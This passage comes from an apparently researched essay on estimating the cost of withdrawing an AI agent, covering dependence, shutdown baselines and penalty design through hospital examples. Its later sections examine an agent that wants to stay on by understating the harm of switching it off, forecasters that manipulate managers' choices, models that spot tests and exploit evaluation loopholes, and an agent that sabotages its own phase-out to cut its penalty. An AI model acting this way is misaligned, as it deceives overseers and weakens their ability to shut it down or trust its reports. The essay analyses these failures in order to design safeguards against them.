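The results may differ partly because Contractor and Reyes fixed the time. Their students could finish a little early but mostly used the full 35 minutes, so those with AI wrote less and read more. Liu and colleagues' participants could type "answer?" and move on.

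How people used the AI also seems to matter. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Contractor and Reyes saw a similar split. Students who had AI write for them produced much better essays at first, but their advantage was gone a week later. In both cases the participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may already have been less motivated. Experiments that randomly assign people to different ways of using AI are more convincing. Contractor and Reyes list six, and in four of them, steering learners away from ready-made answers improved their later test scores.

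There is less evidence about people at work, and it is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite one study in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided after using an AI drafting assistant and junior ones did not, and another in which programmers who had learned a new software library with AI did substantially worse on a test without it. Across 14 experiments on AI and learning, excluding their own, they find an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Using AI therefore does not inevitably create dependence, and designers who want to avoid it have some guidance on how to begin.

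### When a whole country loses access

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned four weeks later. Two teams used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. Both compared the change in Italy with the change in nearby countries over the same period, which removes the effect of anything that happened everywhere at once.

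Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. During the ban, Italian users' output (new projects, code changes and proposed changes) fell by 6.4% overall and by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users. After the ban, overall output returned to its earlier level, but the newest users' output had not fully recovered four weeks later.

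Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, looked only at the four working days before and after Italy's ChatGPT ban, for more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They found no systematic change in the overall output of experienced programmers, apart from a small fall in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers produced more and better work after the ban. They were about 10% more likely to be active on its first two working days, perhaps because they no longer spent time finding and correcting ChatGPT's mistakes. Measured against continued access, this group's loss would be negative.

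Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the short window, but that can't fully explain it, because they estimate a 7.9% fall in the first week alone. The measures also differ. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a user did a given kind of work on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each user did in a week. A programmer who worked on more days but got less done would count as a gain in one study and a loss in the other. The longer study is probably the better guide to output, though neither measures whether the software was any good for its users.

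The teams also disagree about what programmers could use instead. Kreitmeir and Raschky report that Claude and Google's Bard remained accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues report that neither had launched in Europe. Both agree that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot was available, and some people could evade the ban by disguising their location. $V_{\text{off}}$ therefore describes a world in which programmers had partial replacements for ChatGPT. The figures average over everyone, including people who never used ChatGPT. If only half of the Italian programmers used it, and the others were unaffected, the loss per user was about 13%.

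Programmers in the comparison countries still had ChatGPT, so these studies estimate $V_{\text{on}} - V_{\text{off}}$ and can't tell us about $V_{\text{never}}$. Bonabi and colleagues nevertheless describe their result as showing that access to ChatGPT *increases* productivity by 6.4%. That follows only if programmers who lost ChatGPT were as productive as they would have been if they had never had it. If some had already come to rely on it, as Bonabi and colleagues suggest about the newest users, part of the 6.4% is due to dependence. That part may be small, because ChatGPT had been public for only four months.

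A temporary loss can also lead people to postpone work, which makes the loss look larger during the interruption than it is overall. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, the diary study of knowledge workers, participants knew they would get their language models back after four working days, and one of them put off tasks until then. If Italian programmers had mostly been postponing work, their output should have risen above its old level once the ban ended, but on average it did not.

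The diary study had only ten participants, all frequent users in South Korea, and no comparison group, so it can't show how large the loss is. It is more useful for identifying effects that a count of output would miss. Participants settled for lower-quality writing, worked overtime and felt like a burden when asking colleagues for help. They also understood their work better and felt more ownership of it, and some found colleagues more helpful than a model would have been. An estimate of $V_{\text{off}}$ should include these gains.

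### Asking people what they would accept

Economists often value things that have no price by asking how much people would need to be paid to give them up. Somebody who wants 50 euros to go without an AI agent for a month is in effect estimating $V_{\text{on}} - V_{\text{off}}$ for that month. The estimate can include benefits that tests of skill wouldn't measure, such as enjoyment or the comfort of a familiar companion. But it doesn't separate the service the agent provides from the person's dependence on it, and it is reliable only if people know what the agent does for them.

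People often misjudge how much AI helps them. Contractor and Reyes asked their students how much AI had raised their score, or would have raised it, on a test a week after their sessions. Students who had worked without AI expected it to add 25.5 points, 6.5 times the measured effect of 3.9. Those who had worked with AI said 3.0, which is close to the measured effect. Most students at the college already used AI, so general familiarity with it can't explain the difference. Having tried AI on this task made their estimates more accurate. Professionals can be wrong even after trying it. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of experienced software developers who believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

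It would therefore be better to ask people after a real period without the agent. Researchers can also attach real money to the question. They ask each person for the lowest payment they would accept to give up the agent for a month, then draw an amount at random. Anyone who named a lower price receives that amount and gives up the agent. Nobody gains by exaggerating, and because the draw is random, researchers can compare people with similar prices who did and did not lose the agent, which measures the loss itself as well as people's opinion of it.

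Adding up individual answers can badly mislead when a removal would affect everyone. One participant in the diary study said of going without language models that "you're the only one losing out if you don't" use them. Much of the loss this person feared would disappear if everybody else stopped too. Suppose ten companies use agents to write bids for the same contracts. Each would ask for 100 in compensation to give up its agent alone, because it would lose 70 in contracts to the other nine and 30 in extra work. If all ten lost their agents, each would keep its contracts and lose only the 30 in extra work. The individual answers add up to 1,000, but the actual loss would be 300.

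A survey can also underestimate the loss. A clinic might ask for only 20 to give up its agent because it can send urgent cases to a neighbour that still has one. If every clinic in the region lost its agent on the same day, they would have nowhere to send those cases, and each might lose 50. A survey should therefore describe the removal that people are likely to face. Asking about the loss of one's own agent is right when a hospital switches off its agent, but when a developer withdraws a model from all its customers, the question has to state that everybody else will lose it too.

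### Which loss each design measures

| Design | Loss it estimates | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Same people before, during and after AI | Against continuation and against never deployed | Other changes between the periods |
| Random days with and without AI | Against continuation | Absences too short for people to adapt |
| Random groups, one of which never gets the AI, tested without it | Against never deployed | Controls may use AI elsewhere |
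| Sudden ban, compared with places that keep access | Against continuation | Substitutes and evasion |
| Price for giving the AI up | Against continuation, as people expect it | Mistaken beliefs, effects on others |

None of these studies tested a gradual phase-out. The Norwegian doctors knew in advance that they would lose the tool, but the trial wasn't designed to reduce their use of it in stages. To estimate $V_{\text{phase}}$, researchers could randomly assign some workplaces to an immediate switch-off and others to a fixed phase-out schedule, and keep measuring after the schedule ends. If several hospitals did this with agent A, the hospitals with a phase-out would be 35 ahead of the others after the first year (115 against 80) and 45 ahead after the second. A study that stopped after a year would miss part of the benefit of preparing.

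The Polish study gives reason for caution in designing a phase-out schedule. Its doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without the tool, much more practice than most phase-outs would provide at the start. If the tool did cause their detection rate to fall, regular practice without it was not enough to prevent the decline while they could still expect the tool to return.

### When everyone has already used the AI

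It gets harder to find a comparison group that never had the AI as fewer such people remain. At the college where Contractor and Reyes ran their experiment, more than 80% of students already used AI, and the control group went without it for only a single assignment. Any loss from dependence that both groups share cancels out when they are compared, so the experiment can't show how earlier use had affected the way students read and write.

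The best remedy is to record, before deployment, how well staff do the work unaided, and then introduce the agent at different sites in a random order, so that the later sites serve as a control group for the earlier ones. Once the last site has the agent, there is no control group left, and new staff are the most promising source of comparison. A hospital could randomly assign new schedulers to work with or without the agent for their first six months, then test how well both groups schedule without it. This would measure skills that new staff fail to learn, but would miss those that experienced staff have forgotten.

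Another approach is to remove the agent from a few sites for long enough that performance stops improving, and add up how far each site fell short of its final level. With agent A, the hospital gets 80, then 90, then settles at 100, and the shortfall of 30 equals the dependence loss. This method needs no unexposed group, but it misses permanent effects. If the hospital settled at 95 because some knowledge was permanently lost, the shortfall over three years would be only 20, while the true dependence loss would be 35. The method also leaves out lasting benefits such as agent B's records, which raise the level at which the hospital settles.

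If none of this is possible, managers can still estimate the loss against continuation by removing the agent on randomly chosen days or weeks. They can estimate the dependence loss from old records and give it as a range, such as 30 to 48 for agent A, depending on whether the schedulers would have kept improving without it.

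## Choosing a baseline for the purpose and testing it

A hospital with good records could calculate several different figures for the loss from removing the same agent. Before using any of them, its managers need to decide what the figure is for and who will estimate it, then test the measure on agents whose faults they already know. Marklund and colleagues note, for example, that research on side effects uses a baseline to constrain what an agent does, whereas they use the world without the agent to judge how well it has performed.

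### Matching the quantity to the purpose

When managers are deciding whether to keep an agent today, the right quantity is $V_{\text{on}} - V_{\text{off}}$, because removing the agent would leave them with the whole loss, whatever caused it. This difference doesn't account for other options, such as phasing the agent out.

The forecast of $V_{\text{off}}$ also has to include the continuing effects of what the agent did before it was stopped, which are easy to overlook. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of legal powers to halt AI systems, lists six places where somebody can interrupt an agent, from the model that writes its instructions to the power supply. Interrupting the agent at any of them does not undo messages already sent or orders already placed. If the hospital's agent has booked temporary nurses for next month, $V_{\text{off}}$ has to include their wages or the cost of cancelling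 them.

A switch-off can also be temporary, as it was for the two models Anthropic had to withdraw in June 2026. In three weeks without agent A, the hospital would lose about 3 at the average rate for the first year, and perhaps more because the first weeks are the hardest. The figure of 120 applies only if the managers never switch the agent back on.

For emergency planning, the most useful difference is $V_{\text{phase}} - V_{\text{off}}$. It is 45 for A and 15 for B, so preparing in advance matters more with A. There may be very little time in a real emergency. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take its public model down.

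Planners can go wrong if they look only at the difference. It is 45 for both A and D, although a switch-off leaves the hospital at 270 with A and 330 with D. It would also be small if the staff could never relearn the work, because a phase-out would then add little beyond the agent's last months of service. Planners therefore need $V_{\text{off}}$ itself, for the first days as well as for three years.

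British financial regulators already require something like this. A firm has to set a limit on the disruption it could tolerate to each important service, and show that it can stay within that limit in a severe but plausible crisis (Shelby, 2026, *The AI Resilience Gap*). A hospital might decide that it can postpone one day of routine operations but no emergency surgery. Shelby would extend such limits to wrong answers, because an AI system can get steadily worse while still responding on time. The hospital would also decide in advance how many unworkable rotas count as a failure.

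For tracking dependence, $V_{\text{never}} - V_{\text{off}}$ is the natural choice because it doesn't penalise an agent for being useful. It also avoids assuming that an organisation's old abilities will return once an AI system has gone. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that organisations often expect this, when they may lack skilled staff and have lost unwritten knowledge. However, $V_{\text{never}}$ gets harder to estimate every year, and lasting benefits can hide dependence, as they do with D, unless managers track scheduling separately.

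For training, it is usually better to score each action by how far it lowers $V_{\text{off}}$ compared with doing nothing, because this doesn't require an estimate of $V_{\text{never}}$. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a related comparison for pricing the risks of an agent's actions. An action has a price if it changes a listed outside record or system, compared with a null action, and the agent can't freely and immediately reverse the change. Examples include payments, emails and database entries. If a hospital copied these examples, it would price its agent's deletion of the rota files, but not the agent letting staff forget how to draw up a rota.

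A per-action score never penalizes an agent for doing nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* counts this as an advantage, and it does remove one reason to interfere with other people's affairs. But the agent also receives no penalty for failing to write handover notes. If the hospital wants notes, it should make them part of the task.

### Who makes the estimate

The agent should not supply the forecast that others use to judge it. Marklund and colleagues similarly argue that an agent's performance should be evaluated using the beliefs of the designer or a third party, because any beliefs the designer built into the agent are part of what needs evaluating.

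An agent that wanted to stay on would gain by making $V_{\text{off}}$ look low to its managers. If A persuaded them that a switch-off would leave the hospital at 240 instead of 270, the chance of total failure they should accept would rise from 31% to 38%. In training, the same agent would gain by making $V_{\text{off}}$ look high, because that lowers its penalty. Comparing the agent's forecasts in the two settings is therefore an easy way to check its honesty.

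A forecaster with no stake in the agent's survival can still mislead. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, repeats an example from earlier work that carries over easily to the hospital. Suppose a switch-off gives an even chance of a good year, keeping the agent gives a one in four chance, and the managers will pick whichever option looks better. They reward the forecaster with the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. If it is honest, they switch the agent off and its expected score is

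$$0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.5\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69.$$

If it falsely puts the chance of a good year after a switch-off at 20%, they keep the agent, and its expected score is

$$0.25\ln 0.25 + 0.75\ln 0.75 \approx -0.56.$$

The lie benefits the forecaster because a year with the agent is easier to predict. Nobody finds out, because the false forecast was about a switch-off that never took place.

Hudson proposes using two forecasters and rewarding each with its own accuracy score minus the other's. Steering the managers towards a predictable option then raises both accuracy scores equally, so neither forecaster gains. Hudson proves that, in equilibrium, the managers choose the option they would prefer if they knew the truth. In a toy environment, training forecasters to compete this way improved their accuracy and could remove manipulation they had already learned. The main proof assumes that both forecasters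 know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. Two copies of the hospital's agent would be a poor choice, since both might prefer the agent to stay.

Even then, forecasters have only a weak incentive to be accurate about the option nobody takes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) distinguishes accuracy about what can be observed from accuracy about what can't. If managers keep the agent whenever the forecast for a switch-off is bad, a forecaster can have a perfect record and still be badly wrong about $V_{\text{off}}$. Hudson cites a result that accurate forecasts are possible if every option has some chance of being chosen at random, but objects that people often can't commit to a sufficiently bad option. A hospital could hardly switch off its agent everywhere at random. It could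 do so in one clinic for a few weeks, but that trial may be too short and small to show what a full removal would do.

A forecast can also change how prepared people are. Suppose the managers will retrain the staff if they expect a switch-off to leave the hospital at 270, and will do nothing if they expect 300. A forecast of 270 then leads to a result of 300, and a forecast of 300 leads to 270, so both are wrong. Boeken and colleagues discuss the same problem in epidemics, where a forecast of many infections can lead to measures that prevent them. They recommend forecasts conditional on what people do, such as 270 without retraining and 300 with it. This works as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through that choice. They also prove that the usual scoring rules can still fail to reward correct conditional forecasts, so these forecasts still need to be checked.

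Outside estimators may not have enough information. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that nearly all rely on the regulated firm for the knowledge that would justify a stop. Airlines also depend on aircraft manufacturers, but they have kept their own engineers and maintenance departments, so they can challenge what a manufacturer tells them. A hospital that uses an AI agent cannot inspect the underlying model, but it can test its own staff, and those tests matter most for estimating $V_{\text{off}}$. The hospital should not let the agent or its supplier run them.

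### Trying the measure on known cases

A designer can find many faults in a measure before training anything on it by working out how it scores cases where the right answer is known. The hospital's agents A to D are four such cases. The measure should penalize A and D for the dependence they caused, but not B, which left the staff able to cope, or C, which has done nothing to deserve a penalty.

A good measure should also penalise two behaviours. The first is undoing good work. Suppose D halves the benefit of its ward redesign, which lowers its $V_{\text{on}}$, $V_{\text{off}}$ and $V_{\text{phase}}$ by 30 each. The second is building dependence in small steps. Suppose A's dependence loss of 30 grows evenly over 156 weeks. The table's columns on A and D assume that each caused its dependence in a single action, and that D redesigned the wards in a separate action.

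| Measure | A | B | C | D | Undoing good work | Small steps | Visible sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V_{\text{on}} - V_{\text{off}}$ | Punishes | Punishes | Ignores | Punishes | Ignores | Punishes | The agent drops useful work that its task reward doesn't cover |
| $V_{\text{phase}} - V_{\text{off}}$ | Punishes | Punishes | Ignores | Punishes | Ignores | Punishes | Practice handovers go worse as the penalty falls |
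| $V_{\text{never}} - V_{\text{off}}$, one-sided | Punishes | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Punishes | The penalty is zero but staff can't do the job unaided |
| $V_{\text{never}} - V_{\text{off}}$, absolute | Punishes | Punishes | Ignores | Punishes | Rewards | Punishes | Records or improvements disappear once the agent has been paid for them |
| $V_{\text{never}} - V_{\text{off}}$, signed | Punishes | Rewards | Ignores | Rewards | Punishes | Punishes | The agent adds unrelated benefits while staff lose skills |
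| Each action against doing nothing, one-sided, scored weekly | Punishes | Ignores | Ignores | Punishes | Punishes | Ignores | Weekly penalties stay near zero but yearly tests of staff get worse |

Every row contains at least one mistake. Scoring each action comes closest to avoiding mistakes, and fails only when dependence grows too slowly for a weekly estimate to detect. This may be common. One respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, wrote that overreliance "evolves silently" and becomes very hard to reverse. This is one person's opinion, but it fits the way people usually lose skills.

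Most of the signs in the last column will appear only if somebody makes the staff work without the agent. Shelby calls a fallback fictional if the organisation has let the manual process lapse, even if the process is still in its records. The agent may not be to blame. In one of Shelby's examples, a company's AI assistant handles customers' questions, and a staffed call centre can take over if it fails. The company might cut the call centre because the assistant works so well. A hospital should therefore record who changed the staffing, so that it doesn't penalise the agent for a decision its managers made.

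Tests also have to come without warning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. An agent that recognised a practice handover could write excellent notes for that week only. The hospital can guard against this by choosing test dates at random and checking whether usable notes already existed the day before each test.

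### One combined penalty

Adding a yearly estimate of the dependence loss to the weekly scores would catch A's slow damage. It would not catch D's if D's dependence also grew slowly, because the ward redesign would keep $V_{\text{off}}$ above $V_{\text{never}}$. One way to catch both is to combine two comparisons:

$$\max(0,\ V_{\text{never}} - V_{\text{phase}}) + \max(0,\ V_{\text{phase}} - V_{\text{off}} - 20).$$

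The first term applies when even a careful phase-out would leave people worse off than if they had never had the agent. The second applies when a sudden switch-off would be much worse than a gradual one. The 20 allows for the work that any useful agent does while its owners phase it out.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V_{\text{never}} - V_{\text{phase}}$ | −15 | −30 | 0 | −75 |
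| $V_{\text{phase}} - V_{\text{off}}$ | 45 | 15 | 0 | 45 |
| Combined penalty | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

D now gets the same penalty as A, because its lasting benefit of 60 raises $V_{\text{phase}}$ and $V_{\text{off}}$ equally and so cancels out of the difference between them. D could also remove the penalty by retraining the staff, as the hospital would want. $V_{\text{off}}$ would then rise from 330 to 360 while $V_{\text{phase}}$ stayed at 375, and the difference of 15 would fall within the allowance.

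The first term is zero for all four agents, but it can count a loss that the second term misses. If an agent had destroyed knowledge that nobody could recover, and the hospital would be at 250 after either kind of removal, the first term would be 50 and the second would be zero.

The allowance is arbitrary. Any number from 15 up to just below 45 would separate A and D from B, but A's penalty would be 30 with an allowance of 15 and almost nothing with an allowance just below 45. A very useful agent can also exceed the allowance without doing harm. Suppose agent G is worth 160 a year, has caused no dependence, and would leave the hospital at 300 after a switch-off. If a one-year phase-out provides half a year's worth of its extra service, as it does with A, $V_{\text{phase}}$ is 330. G's penalty is then 10, even though switching it off would leave the hospital as well off as if it had never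 used G.

Shelby hopes that researchers will find ways to calibrate thresholds for dependence on AI instead of asserting them. To calibrate the allowance, a hospital could phase out the agent at a site whose staff can already do the work unaided. Any advantage the phase-out has over a sudden switch-off there must come from the agent's continued service, so the hospital could subtract that amount instead of the 20. If it did this for each agent, A and D would each have a penalty of 30, and B and G would have none. This would be an improvement, but the hospital would have to estimate another quantity for every agent.

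The formula's second weakness is that an agent can lower its penalty by making its own phase-out go badly. If D refused to help train the staff and $V_{\text{phase}}$ fell from 375 to 350, the difference from $V_{\text{off}}$ would fall to 20 and the penalty would disappear, although the staff would be no better prepared for a sudden switch-off. D would lose nothing by refusing unless its owners actually phased it out. The forecast of $V_{\text{phase}}$ should therefore assume a competent, standard handover, whatever the agent would do. Managers planning a real removal would still need a forecast that takes the agent's behaviour into account.

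The combined penalty also doesn't count the harm when D spoils the wards, since that lowers $V_{\text{phase}}$ and $V_{\text{off}}$ by the same amount. The per-action score does count it, which is a good reason to use both measures, as long as the agent isn't penalized twice for the same loss.

### Setting the weight and testing in stages

The designer still has to choose *β*, the weight on the penalty. Suppose, as before, that retraining the staff would lower A's $V_{\text{on}}$ by 20. It would also remove A's combined penalty of 25, so A gains by retraining them if *β* is above 0.8. G could avoid its penalty of 10 by cutting its work from 160 to 140 a year, but this would lower its $V_{\text{on}}$ by 60, so G gains only if *β* is above 6. The useful range for *β* is therefore between 0.8 and 6.

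Lindner and colleagues warn that designers can miss such a range. Designers usually start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does what they want. A designer who tried 14, then 7, then 0 would see useful agents holding back at the first two settings and no retraining at the third, and might wrongly conclude that the penalty doesn't work. Smaller steps help, but the designer doesn't know in advance how small they need to be.

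Lindner and colleagues recommend adjusting the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight together, and testing them in a series of environments that get closer to real use. Their example is a trading system, which its designers can run on past market data and then on deliberately extreme inputs. For the hospital, the designers could reasonably start with old rotas, then simulate a week with half the staff ill, then try one clinic. At each stage they should look for the signs of failure in the table, because the penalty may be falling for the wrong reason.

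### Can a baseline be neutral about values?

A more general objection to penalties of this kind is that no baseline can be neutral, safe and useful at once. A measure that uses no information about human values has to treat all large changes alike. If it is strict enough to rule out every disaster, it will probably rule out much useful work too, because curing a disease is also a large change. Loosening it enough to allow the cure may also allow a disaster of the same size.

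Stuart Armstrong objected that a pedestrian's death is bad but a pigeon flying off the road is fine, so the agent needs to know what the objects in its world mean. Vika replied that a baseline shows "what happens by default", not what should happen, and that the deviation measure determines which of the agent's effects matter. In Vika's view, the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo either the death or the pigeon's departure. A measure based on lost options would then penalize the death much more, because it closes off more possibilities.

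Koen Holtman, another commenter, doubted that this could go far enough. He argued that people have particular views about how many pigeons or cats it would be worth running over to save one human, and that it would be surprising if counting options reproduced them. Turner replied that preventing catastrophic power-seeking would not require such knowledge, but that fully avoiding unwanted side effects would. Vika also accepted that impact measures probably need some of this knowledge, and suggested that agents might learn part of it from how people have arranged the world.

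So the reply defends the baseline by moving the question of values elsewhere. That is less of a problem for removal cost than for a general impact measure, because removal cost was never value-neutral. Each *V* is a forecast of human welfare, and somebody has to decide what welfare includes. They could get this wrong, for example by counting completed operations and leaving out how exhausted the nurses are.

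The default also becomes less clear once people rely on an agent. In the same discussion, Vika compares doing nothing with never having been deployed, and says that if someone dies while an agent is undeployed, the agent isn't responsible. That seems right for an agent that never existed. But if A stops work after three years and a patient dies because nobody can draw up the theatre schedule, doing nothing is part of the cause. Two worlds could be called the default here, and choosing between $V_{\text{never}}$ and $V_{\text{off}}$ requires a judgment about what the agent owes to people who depend on it.

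Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could prompt the agent to ask its designers for feedback instead of automatically lowering its reward, which would leave more of these judgments to people. If the hospital's agent were about to move the rota into a new format, and the forecast of $V_{\text{off}}$ fell by more than an agreed amount, the agent would have to stop and ask. The managers might approve the change and order a printed copy. This approach depends on the forecast coming from somewhere other than the agent, and it works badly for dependence that grows by 0.19 a week, since no single step would be large enough to prompt the question.
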